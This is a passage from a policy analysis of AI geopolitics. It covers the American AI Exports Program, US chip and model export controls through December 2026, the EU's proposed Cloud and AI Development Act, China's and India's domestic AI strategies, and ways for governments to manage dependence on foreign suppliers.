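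Beijing presents all this as sharing. At a conference in Shanghai three days after Trump signed his order, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies, and offered Chinese experience and products, particularly to developing countries. At home, according to Chan, the government gives higher priority to using AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and schools, than to building AI with general human-level intelligence. Both accounts fit a policy of making models cheap and widely available. They are also compatible with a wish for influence, which free models serve as well.

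Chinese success with models complicates the American idea of offering a full stack. A company in Nairobi can run Qwen on Nvidia chips, which earns money for an American supplier but gets the company's programmers used to a Chinese model. The American programme cannot offer that combination. Chan suggests paying American companies to develop open-weight models, since most of them earn more by selling access to closed ones.

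### Would the sales happen anyway?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the American AI Exports Program comes from people who want it to succeed. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that it could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The Berlin think tank GPPi, in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), doubts that companies need the help, because their worldwide sales channels already seem to work well. If so, Washington might claim credit for sales that would have happened without the programme.

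There is some evidence that American companies would make some of these deals without the export programme. In November 2025, more than four months before the call for proposals, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Cisco and the Saudi company HUMAIN to build up to one gigawatt of AI data centres by 2030. The companies had been working together since May, before Trump signed the order. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The total value of export deals would therefore be a poor measure of the programme's effect. If the programme backs ten sales of 100 million dollars each, officials could announce a billion dollars of exports, but if eight of those sales would have gone ahead anyway, it has added only 200 million.

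Before the call opened, CNAS (2025) had proposed to remedy this by spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver. It recommended concentrating on "swing markets", countries that matter more to Washington than to private investors. *America's AI Exports Program*, from IFP, another Washington think tank, responds to the doubters that governments can offer diplomatic and regulatory help that no company can. But it accepts that the money is modest and that officials cannot negotiate everywhere.

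The call for proposals adopts only part of this advice. It favours markets where American help could change a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, but it allows designation for any foreign market and sets no limit on numbers. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* predicts that companies will move towards easy markets and officials will favour deals with political backing. That seems a real danger, because 33 consortia are already entitled to priority and there are too few staff to serve them.

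### Selling and restricting at once

On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 consortia, it also filed a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Singapore had been one of the first to sign up to Pax Silica. Five months before the rule, the order that shut off Anthropic's top models had also hit allies, and a legal analysis listed in Just Security's *Export Controls* called the order's breadth "unprecedented".

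Supporters can answer that exports and controls work together. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, argues that America should export its advanced compute, "just not to China". On that view, checks on resale make wide exports safe. Washington, however, has licensed sales to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records do not show that any arrived. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed treating countries in tiers and using chips to bargain with those that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. It warned that American companies would lose major foreign markets if there were too much control.

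The November rule exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian firm may have to wait for a licence to buy its own accelerators, while Amazon or Microsoft can install the same chips in Brazil and rent them out. This limits resale, but it also pushes customers to rent chips rather than buy them, which leaves them more exposed to a sudden cut-off. A designated consortium's priority in licensing also becomes more valuable as more countries need licences.

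### Why buyers may hesitate

Foreign governments can read what American officials tell American voters. Kratsios promises partners a "sovereign" AI stack, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, speaks of a future of AI "led by the United States". A government that reads that American systems are nearly impossible to replace has good reason to keep a second supplier.

Leicht replies that the seller also has something to lose. A country that receives a useless package can still develop its own technology or buy from China, so American companies have an interest in serving it well. This argument is persuasive while the buyer has a choice, but it would weaken over time if the strategy works, because the path dependence that keeps customers loyal would also make their threat to leave less credible. A binding promise to limit cut-offs would address the worry more directly, but designation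 under the American programme does not include one.

Some benefits do not require customers to stay. Nvidia earns money from a sale even if the buyer moves to Huawei five years later. But lasting influence over standards, protection against Chinese rivals and political leverage all depend on leaving being expensive or slow for the buyer. In the earlier example of a ministry and its cloud company, tools that cut the cost of moving from 15 million euros to 1 million would lower the supplier's maximum price from 14 million euros a year to 11.2 million. The strategic case for exporting therefore depends on whether adopting a stack today makes it hard for the buyer to switch later.

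## The case for withholding chips and models

Supporters of withholding doubt that American chips would lock China in, because Beijing is determined to replace them. They expect a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia to train its models on Nvidia's chips until Huawei's are good enough, and then switch. The United States would earn some revenue, but its main rival would get computing power in the years when it was hardest to find.

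Beijing's conduct in 2026 lends this some support. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that still outperforms Chinese ones, Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying it so that they would order domestic chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, take this as a sign that China does not put having the most capable AI above every other goal. But it also suggests that open sales would not have kept China on American hardware. The episode complicates the case for withholding chips too, because chips that China declines to buy cannot help it catch up.

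### Why ration access

While chips are scarce, each one sold to a Chinese company is one that an American or allied company cannot have. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first refusal on AI chips. The act did not become law. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he thinks it would have amounted to a ban on sales to China, since American demand far exceeds supply.

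Selling a chip also uses up leverage, because the buyer keeps it, whereas Washington can quickly cut off a customer that rents.

McGuire also argues that a lead in AI becomes more valuable over time, because developers use their own models to speed up research. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to develop, and each generation makes its developer's research 50% faster. The leader has generation 1, and a rival one year behind has generation 0. The leader needs eight months for its next generation and just over five for the one after. After 20 months, the rival reaches generation 2, but the leader already has generation 5. The rival is still a year behind, but the gap has grown from one generation to three.

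If the rival could use the leader's newest model in its own research, both would work at the same speed and the gap would stay at one generation. McGuire says Chinese labs already use American models this way, and he wants limits on their access to models as well as chips. Without that access, the gap would probably grow more slowly than in the example, because the speed of research depends on chips and experiments as well as models.

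A long lead over China would also give Washington time to regulate AI well at home. McGuire recalls that the Biden administration spent a year discussing a single rule on chip exports. He argues that a government that is level with China cannot risk such delays and will write worse rules in a hurry.

### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the controls. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to decide which exports from the United States need a licence. The act also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. American agencies must normally give advance notice and take public comment before changing their rules, but BIS is exempt, so a new control can take effect on the day it is published.

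A licence requirement can be close to a ban or fairly mild, depending on how BIS reviews applications. BIS may apply a "presumption of denial", which means it starts from the position that it will refuse, or it may use case-by-case review and weigh each application on its merits.

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The US government still has some legal control over them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from it. TSMC cannot make advanced chips without such equipment, so the rule can apply to them.

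If a company in the United States gives a foreign employee access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a *deemed export*. McGuire says the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule to avoid disrupting American business. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that barring foreign nationals from frontier models would lock out most of the labs' own engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. That figure overstates the problem, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover, but a lab could still lose a large part of its research staff at once.

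BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an *is-informed letter*. It binds only the company that receives it, and BIS need not publish it. The order that led Anthropic to disable its two best models in June 2026 took this form.

It is less clear how such a letter can apply to a model that runs on American servers. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of hosted software that foreigners could use but not download, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). McGuire thought there were probably ways to regulate remote use of a model, but could not tell which one BIS had chosen without seeing the letter.

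### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The first broad rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, so it covered chipmaking equipment as well as accelerators. A year later BIS tightened the chip limits and extended them to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent, so that a firm in Shenzhen could not buy restricted chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls, and widened the foreign direct product rule.

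The Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, though trusted data centres could get more. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

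The framework also placed the first controls on *model weights*, a model's trained parameters. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempted open-weight models. Another rule that month required foundries such as TSMC to presume that any advanced chip they made for an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip, unless they could show otherwise. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through front companies.

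Companies were due to start complying with most of the framework on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and promised a replacement, which took 18 months to appear.

The delay created a problem that nobody seems to have intended. The framework had deleted the clause on Chinese-owned companies abroad because a worldwide licence requirement made it redundant. McGuire says that once the administration stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some companies concluded they could sell Nvidia's best chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that they could not. Trump officials dispute that there was a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg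 Traurig, also describes the licence requirement for these subsidiaries as in force since November 2023. If companies did ship chips this way, the government may not know how many, because they would not have applied for licences.

Meanwhile Washington had begun to allow some sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

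- the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them;
- shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could sell up to 500,000 in China. The government also collects a 25% tariff on these chips. The supply conditions address the worry about scarcity quite well, but not the worry that China will use the chips to train better models. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell chips in China.

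### Government approval of new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of powerful models. Developers would let officials test a model's hacking abilities for 30 days before its release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. Ten days later Anthropic received its letter. The Commerce Department soon reversed its ban on one of the two models, Fable 5, but the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

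In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework for it, which was due by 1 August, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a model with a foreign government. A company may be free to refuse the review, but it knows BIS can reply with a letter, so the review is voluntary only in a narrow sense.

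McGuire expects access to frontier models to settle into tiers: the American government and leading American companies first, then other American companies, then close allies. He compares this to how states share advanced weapons. Such a system would resemble the AI Diffusion Rule in some ways, but foreign governments cannot plan around a framework they have not seen, whereas they could read that rule and see where they stood.

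### The rules in December 2026

The promised replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

| Layer | Main American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Licence for advanced tools going to China |
| Chip manufacture | Foundries must presume that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is a restricted AI chip, with fewer ways to show otherwise than before |
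| Best accelerators | Presumption of denial for China and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| H200 and weaker restricted chips | Case-by-case review for sales from the United States to China, on the January conditions |
| Accelerators for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licence, except for companies with American headquarters |
| Remote computing power | Licence for data centres that supply large amounts to Chinese companies |
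| Models | No general export rule; review before release, backed by letters to single companies |

The limit on remote access is the main addition. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the 2009 opinion allowed. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*. BIS calculates this score from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Companies from other countries under American arms embargoes face the same limit.

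Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Operators must count data centres together if they share work as a single system. An owner that buys chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for their recommendation systems.

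A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. These would be of little use for training a frontier model, which needs many closely linked chips, but they could work for inference. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of findings by a chip research firm, reports that Chinese labs may respond by training their models in China and running them abroad.

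Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill that would extend export control law to cover remote access. Another proposal, the MATCH Act, would push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service some machines in China that American firms cannot.

The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places. One way is to have a chip answer coded messages from computers at known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since a poor connection could also cause the delay. Location checks could expose a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company remotely using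 a chip in Malaysia. To detect remote use, the data centre's operator would have to check who its customers are.

### Objections and replies

Controls cost American companies and their customers money. AIAIAI.FYI reports that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the November rule. Supporters can reply that other buyers will take the chips while there is a shortage. That argument is convincing for Nvidia unless supply catches up with demand, but less so for a data centre in Malaysia that built its business around Chinese customers.

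Smuggling is a more direct problem, because it gives China chips without giving Washington any control over them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That exceeds the capacity that AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN plan to build by 2030. McGuire proposes requiring licences for the countries that smugglers use, as BIS has now done for five of them. But enforcement also depends on politics. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department acted too late against the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

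Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, and that other countries should be wary of relying on AI they do not control. McGuire accepts that America's allies should be nervous, but thinks they have no real alternative, and that even second-tier access to American AI is better than joining China's system. He is probably right for now, but the models of Clayton and colleagues suggest that American power over allies would fall sharply if they built even a modest alternative.

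Critics also say that withholding technology leads China to develop substitutes faster. Chatham House points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on artificial data. It concludes that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint on their own. Supporters can answer that a developer with ten times as many chips can adopt the same methods and stay ahead. The American ban does give Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia's best chips. But Beijing's resistance to Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that it would have steered many of them to Huawei anyway.

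## The case for building a domestic stack

Supporters of a domestic stack argue that no foreign supplier can promise to defy its own government. Amazon or Microsoft can offer a European ministry ten years of service at a fixed price and intend to deliver it, but neither can agree to disobey an American court or export order. Supporters conclude that the risk goes away only when the owners of the service answer to the law of the ministry's own country.

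The best-known European proposal is EuroStack, which Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone set out in a February 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They want European suppliers at every layer, from raw materials and chips to cloud services and AI, and estimate the cost at about 300 billion euros over ten years.

### Why the market may not restore competition

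European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%. These figures come from the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law that would favour European cloud services in the public sector. European firms lost share even though the market grew strongly during those years, giving them plenty of new customers to compete for.

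Supporters explain this as a loop. The largest providers earn the most and can spend the most on new services, which attract more customers. Engineers move to the companies with the biggest systems, and some later start firms nearby. The EU spends 264 billion euros a year on proprietary American IT, according to a Commission strategy quoted in Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. EuroStack's ten-year budget is less than 14 months of that spending. But some of the 264 billion stays in Europe, where American companies pay staff and build data centres.

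Competition law has done little so far. EU rules now make it easier to switch cloud providers, but the Commission concedes that they do nothing to create European ones. The Commission opened three investigations in November 2025, but by June 2026 it had not placed any cloud service under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms.

The Commission wants European cloud providers to double their market share to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, cutting the foreign share from 85% to 70% would reduce the harm from a cut-off by more than a third, if all the foreign providers answered to one government and European services could do the same work. That would be a large gain in security, even though foreign companies would still hold most of the market.

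### What the CLOUD Act allows

Europe's main legal concern is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Keeping data on a server in Frankfurt therefore gives little protection if the provider's American parent can access the data or instruct the subsidiary that runs the server.

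Under the CLOUD Act, investigators generally need a warrant to read the content of European emails or documents, so they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The power to shut down a service comes from sanctions and export controls, not the act, so repealing it would not reduce the risk of a cut-off.

A provider can challenge an order, but the act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have signed an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have signed one, while the EU opened talks in 2019 and still had no agreement at the end of 2025. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, under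 oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened.

### "Sovereign" clouds with American technology

American hyperscalers have responded with what they call sovereign clouds. Amazon opened one in Brandenburg in January 2026, with separate infrastructure and staff in the EU, run by a German company that Amazon owns. In France, the defence and technology group Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in French data centres.

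Separate systems and local staff make it harder in practice for an American parent company to reach the data. Customers can also encrypt their files and keep the keys, so the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works better for an archive than for an AI assistant, because a model has to process readable text. Some processors can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but the customer must trust the chip's designer, which is usually American.

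The Commission argues that these products don't solve the main problems, since the provider is still subject to foreign law and a foreign government can still disrupt the service. That is a fair description of Amazon's version but seems too sweeping for S3NS, where a French-controlled company holds the data and the most direct action Washington could take would be to stop Google from sending software updates. S3NS could probably keep running for months without them, although security flaws would build up.

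### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would require

The Commission proposed the act on 3 June 2026. Each member state would have a year from its entry into force to identify the public services that matter for public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence. Officials would consider how sensitive the data is, what a foreign government could do with it, and what would happen if the service stopped. They would then assign each activity a minimum "assurance level" of 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would need level 1. States would repeat the exercise every two years, and the Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate.

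The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what a provider must do to reach each level. The requirements are cumulative, so a provider at level 3 must also meet those of levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, if the provider has a company in the EU | Equipment and customer data stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise; no home law that makes the provider report unexploited software flaws to its government | The provider itself, then a national authority |
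| 2 | Anyone, if the provider can show that its home state cannot read the data, disrupt the service or impose sanctions through it | Staff and technical support in the EU; no use of the data to train foreign AI; a full list of software components; a plan for replacing foreign ones | Independent auditor, then a national authority |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | Staff with EU citizenship; support only from companies free of foreign control | Independent auditor, then a national authority |
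| 4 | EU owners only | The highest cybersecurity certificate; no foreign control over how the software develops | Independent auditor, then a national authority |

The level 1 rule on software flaws seems to target China, which since 2021 has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days. Amazon and Microsoft could probably meet level 1 easily.

The effect of Level 2 is harder to predict. It permits American ownership but requires the provider to prevent American access and disruption, while the CLOUD Act and export controls are designed to compel both. If auditors accept encryption and a separate European subsidiary as sufficient, American hyperscalers will keep much of the sensitive public market, but a stricter auditor might find that no American-owned company can pass.

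The Commission can approve a country for level 3 only if it finds that the country's government cannot make providers degrade a service or enforce foreign sanctions, does not hold back advanced technology, and opens its own market to European cloud companies. Agence Europe reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, thinks the CLOUD Act makes level 3 very difficult for American companies. The June order that shut off Anthropic's top models suggests that the United States would fail on the other conditions too. Japan and Switzerland, which the Commission consulted on the proposal, look like better candidates.

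Read literally, the act would allow Nvidia accelerators at level 4 but forbid the Nvidia software they need, which the drafters may not have intended. The levels apply to software but not hardware, and Nvidia, an American company, controls the development of that software. An AI service would then need either an exemption or European accelerators, which hardly exist.

Assuming the Leipzig hospital is public, it could keep its AI assistant on Amazon's servers at level 1, but would have at most 12 months to leave them at level 3. The levels include no separate test for AI models, though an auditor would presumably treat a hosted model as part of the service's software.

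### How much public buying it would affect

Level 1 would apply to nearly all public bodies that buy cloud services, though state-owned utilities would be exempt. It would cover even small contracts, whereas EU procurement law normally applies only above certain values, as the law firm Eubelius points out in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at only about 1%. How much business American companies lose will depend on the shares for levels 2 and 3, which rest on assessments that governments have yet to make.

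A public body could ignore its assigned level if no approved service can do the job, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if the cost would be "disproportionate". The act does not define that word. Eubelius compares it with the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. Under that test, the ministry in the earlier example would have to move if only annual fees counted, because a rival's fee is only 10% higher. If the 15 million euro cost of moving also counted, leaving would be 40% more expensive over five years, and the ministry could stay. An exemption that counts moving costs would therefore excuse the customers with the most severe lock-in.

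Public bodies buying innovative cloud or AI services would also have to give credit for European technology, including hardware. The Commission suggests up to 15 points out of 120 and insists that these points must not decide the result. Eubelius doubts that anyone can guarantee this. For example, an American bidder might score 95 on the other criteria and 2 for European technology, while a European bidder scores 85 and 14. The European bidder would then win the contract by 99 to 97.

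The act's preference for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, is weaker than the title "open source first" suggests. Governments would only have to encourage public bodies to use it, taking account of security, cost and how well it works. A body that chooses to publish its own software would have to list it in a shared EU catalogue. Open code reduces dependence because another company can take over its maintenance, but somebody still has to pay for that work.

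### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the act. The Commission was due to present it to national officials on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow. The act was still a proposal a week later, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) described support from several European groups and opposition mostly from outside the EU. Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be among the hardest points for Parliament and the Council to negotiate.

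Even a quick agreement would take years to have an effect. If the act entered into force in mid-2027, governments would have until mid-2028 to finish their assessments, and public bodies could take until mid-2029 to move.

On the same day, the Commission proposed revising the EU's Chips Act. The revision would promote investment in advanced chips and bring chipmakers together with likely buyers, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Großwald adds that the revision would let the EU invest directly in cross-border chip projects more easily. The two laws depend on each other, because European accelerators would need customers, and a European cloud without those accelerators would still rely on Nvidia.

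### China and India

China has gone much further, and its policy covers hardware. The 2021 five-year plan made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic foundation of national development. In 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal, the agency that supervises state-owned companies issued Document 79, a confidential order for them to replace foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. The Financial Times reported that procurement guidelines from late 2023 steer government bodies away from computers with Intel and AMD processors. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

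Since January 2026 China has also cut the price of domestic products by 20% when it compares bids in government procurement, so a domestic offer of 12 million yuan counts as 9.6 million and beats a foreign offer of 10 million. This preference is stronger and more predictable than Europe's 15 points. The orders to state companies and data centres go further, since they leave buyers no choice. They guarantee a market for Huawei and other suppliers even while those suppliers' products lag behind foreign ones, which is what EuroStack's supporters want for European firms. But Beijing can order state companies to accept worse equipment, whereas a European government would have to persuade hospitals, courts and voters to accept it.

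India has chosen a narrower aim. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about 1.25 billion dollars. The mission subsidises computing power for Indian companies and researchers and helps Indian developers, such as the start-up Sarvam, train models from scratch. Much of that computing power comes from Nvidia chips in privately owned Indian data centres. A foreign government could not easily switch off an Indian model running there, but it could block the sale of chips for the next one.

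### Costs, weaker products and trade disputes

Critics first object that American hyperscalers plan to spend far more in 2026 alone than EuroStack has budgeted for ten years. Earlier efforts such as the European cloud project Gaia-X also give reason for caution. Supporters can reply that Europe can protect its courts and hospitals without matching that spending, and they see the extra cost as insurance. In the earlier example, leaving costs the ministry 20 million euros more over five years than staying, while a sudden cut-off would cost it 180 million. Moving to a domestic supplier would be worth the extra cost if the chance of a cut-off in those five years were above about 11%. That is a high probability for a ministry in an allied country, but a cut-off could cost a hospital network or a power grid much more.

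Domestic products may also be worse. A weaker model could miss something in a patient's notes, and a small cloud company may have fewer people to defend it against hackers. The act's exemptions help where no adequate European service exists. Some evidence suggests that European companies can already do part of the work. *Protectionist EU cloud rules will curb US Big Tech firms' access* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports that the Commission awarded a 180-million-euro sovereign cloud contract only to European providers earlier in 2026. But the award doesn't show that they will perform the contract well, and ordinary cloud storage is easier to replace than a frontier model.

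Another drawback is delay. Inside Global Tech warns that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need, and that governments may assign different levels to the same kind of work. A provider could then qualify to serve hospitals in one country but not in another, which would defeat the purpose of a single European market.

Foreign companies call the act discriminatory. CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), sent to EU ministers in June by business associations from countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, stresses Europe's tradition of openness. The Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that allows measures necessary to protect public order. This defence is fairly strong for levels 3 and 4, which apply only after a risk assessment. It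 is weaker for the points awarded for European hardware and software, which apply even when a contract involves no risk to public order. The Commission's aim of doubling European providers' market share also weakens the defence, because it makes a security law look like industrial policy.

Washington may retaliate with more than tariffs. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the United States has already increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Europe would still need American chips, models and cloud services for several years after passing the act, so it would be provoking its main supplier before it had a replacement. Supporters can answer that waiting will not make this easier while the dependence grows, and that Europe can use ASML's machines as leverage, but hospitals would still be exposed to retaliation in the meantime.

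## The case for mixing suppliers and bargaining for access

Few states have the EU's budget, and even the EU would need American chips for years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs three to five billion dollars. The cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a country that bought such a cluster would soon need a bigger one. Many researchers therefore advise governments to manage their dependence by controlling the few services that matter most, keeping substitutes ready and having something that their suppliers need.

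The model of Clayton and colleagues suggests that partial independence can help a lot. In the earlier example, moving to a domestic supplier would be worthwhile for the ministry if the chance of a cut-off within five years were above about 11%. Suppose the ministry instead kept its American supplier and spent a million euros a year on the ten-day standby system. The standby system would save 160 million euros in a cut-off, so it would be worthwhile if the chance were above about 3%. But the American supplier would still hold the ministry's data.

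### Three versions of the argument

Tanner and colleagues call their approach "managed interdependence". They want governments to ask four questions about each layer of the stack:

- Would losing it stop the rest of the stack from working?
- Could the government improve its position within three to five years?
- Do real alternatives exist?
- If not, could the government reduce the risk in some other way?

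Most countries need accelerators but cannot make them at home within five years, so the sensible response is to vary suppliers and hold spares. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to Brookings, which published the report, and would lose sales if countries built their own stacks. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings, and Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no outside funding, reach a similar view on cost.

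*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), sorts a government's choices into control, steer and depend. A state might own the computers that run its hospitals, steer private companies through regulation and procurement, and depend on foreign suppliers for frontier models. The paper also distinguishes "maker" dependence, in which a country negotiates joint development or technology transfer, from "taker" dependence, in which it adopts a finished system it cannot change or inspect.

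Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026, after the order that shut off Anthropic's top models. To prepare for the next cut-off, they want governments to add the risk to national risk registers and regularly practise switching to models run domestically.

The main disagreement is between Song and colleagues, who say that failing to use the best AI is itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty, and Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry more about losing it suddenly. The June order shows that foreign users can lose access suddenly, but they got the more widely used model back after 19 days. A government that had avoided American models altogether would have given up far more than 19 days of use.

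Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express the trade-off mathematically. They score a country's openness to foreign AI, O, from 0 (isolated) to 1 (fully connected). Each step towards openness brings a smaller benefit than the last, but adds the same amount of risk. Their equations imply that the best level is

O = (1 − α) × g ÷ c − 1 ÷ k

Here α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, and c is the cost of exposure to foreigners. If α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and c is 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If a cut-off led the government to double its estimate of c to 1, the best level would fall to 0.25. Isolation would become the best choice only if c reached 2.

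The shape of the curves makes a middle answer likely, so this does not prove that a middle course is right. The model also treats ten foreign suppliers the same as one, so it cannot show the value of mixing suppliers.

### Stored models and spare suppliers

The most direct protection against losing access to a foreign model is to keep an open-weight model in the country, with enough computing power to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services. They advise storing the weights locally, because a government can block a download site as easily as a hosted model. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

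A ministry that keeps a model's weights as a fallback also needs the hardware to run it and staff who have used it before an emergency. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for Kimi K3, so a ministry with eight could store the model but would struggle to run it.

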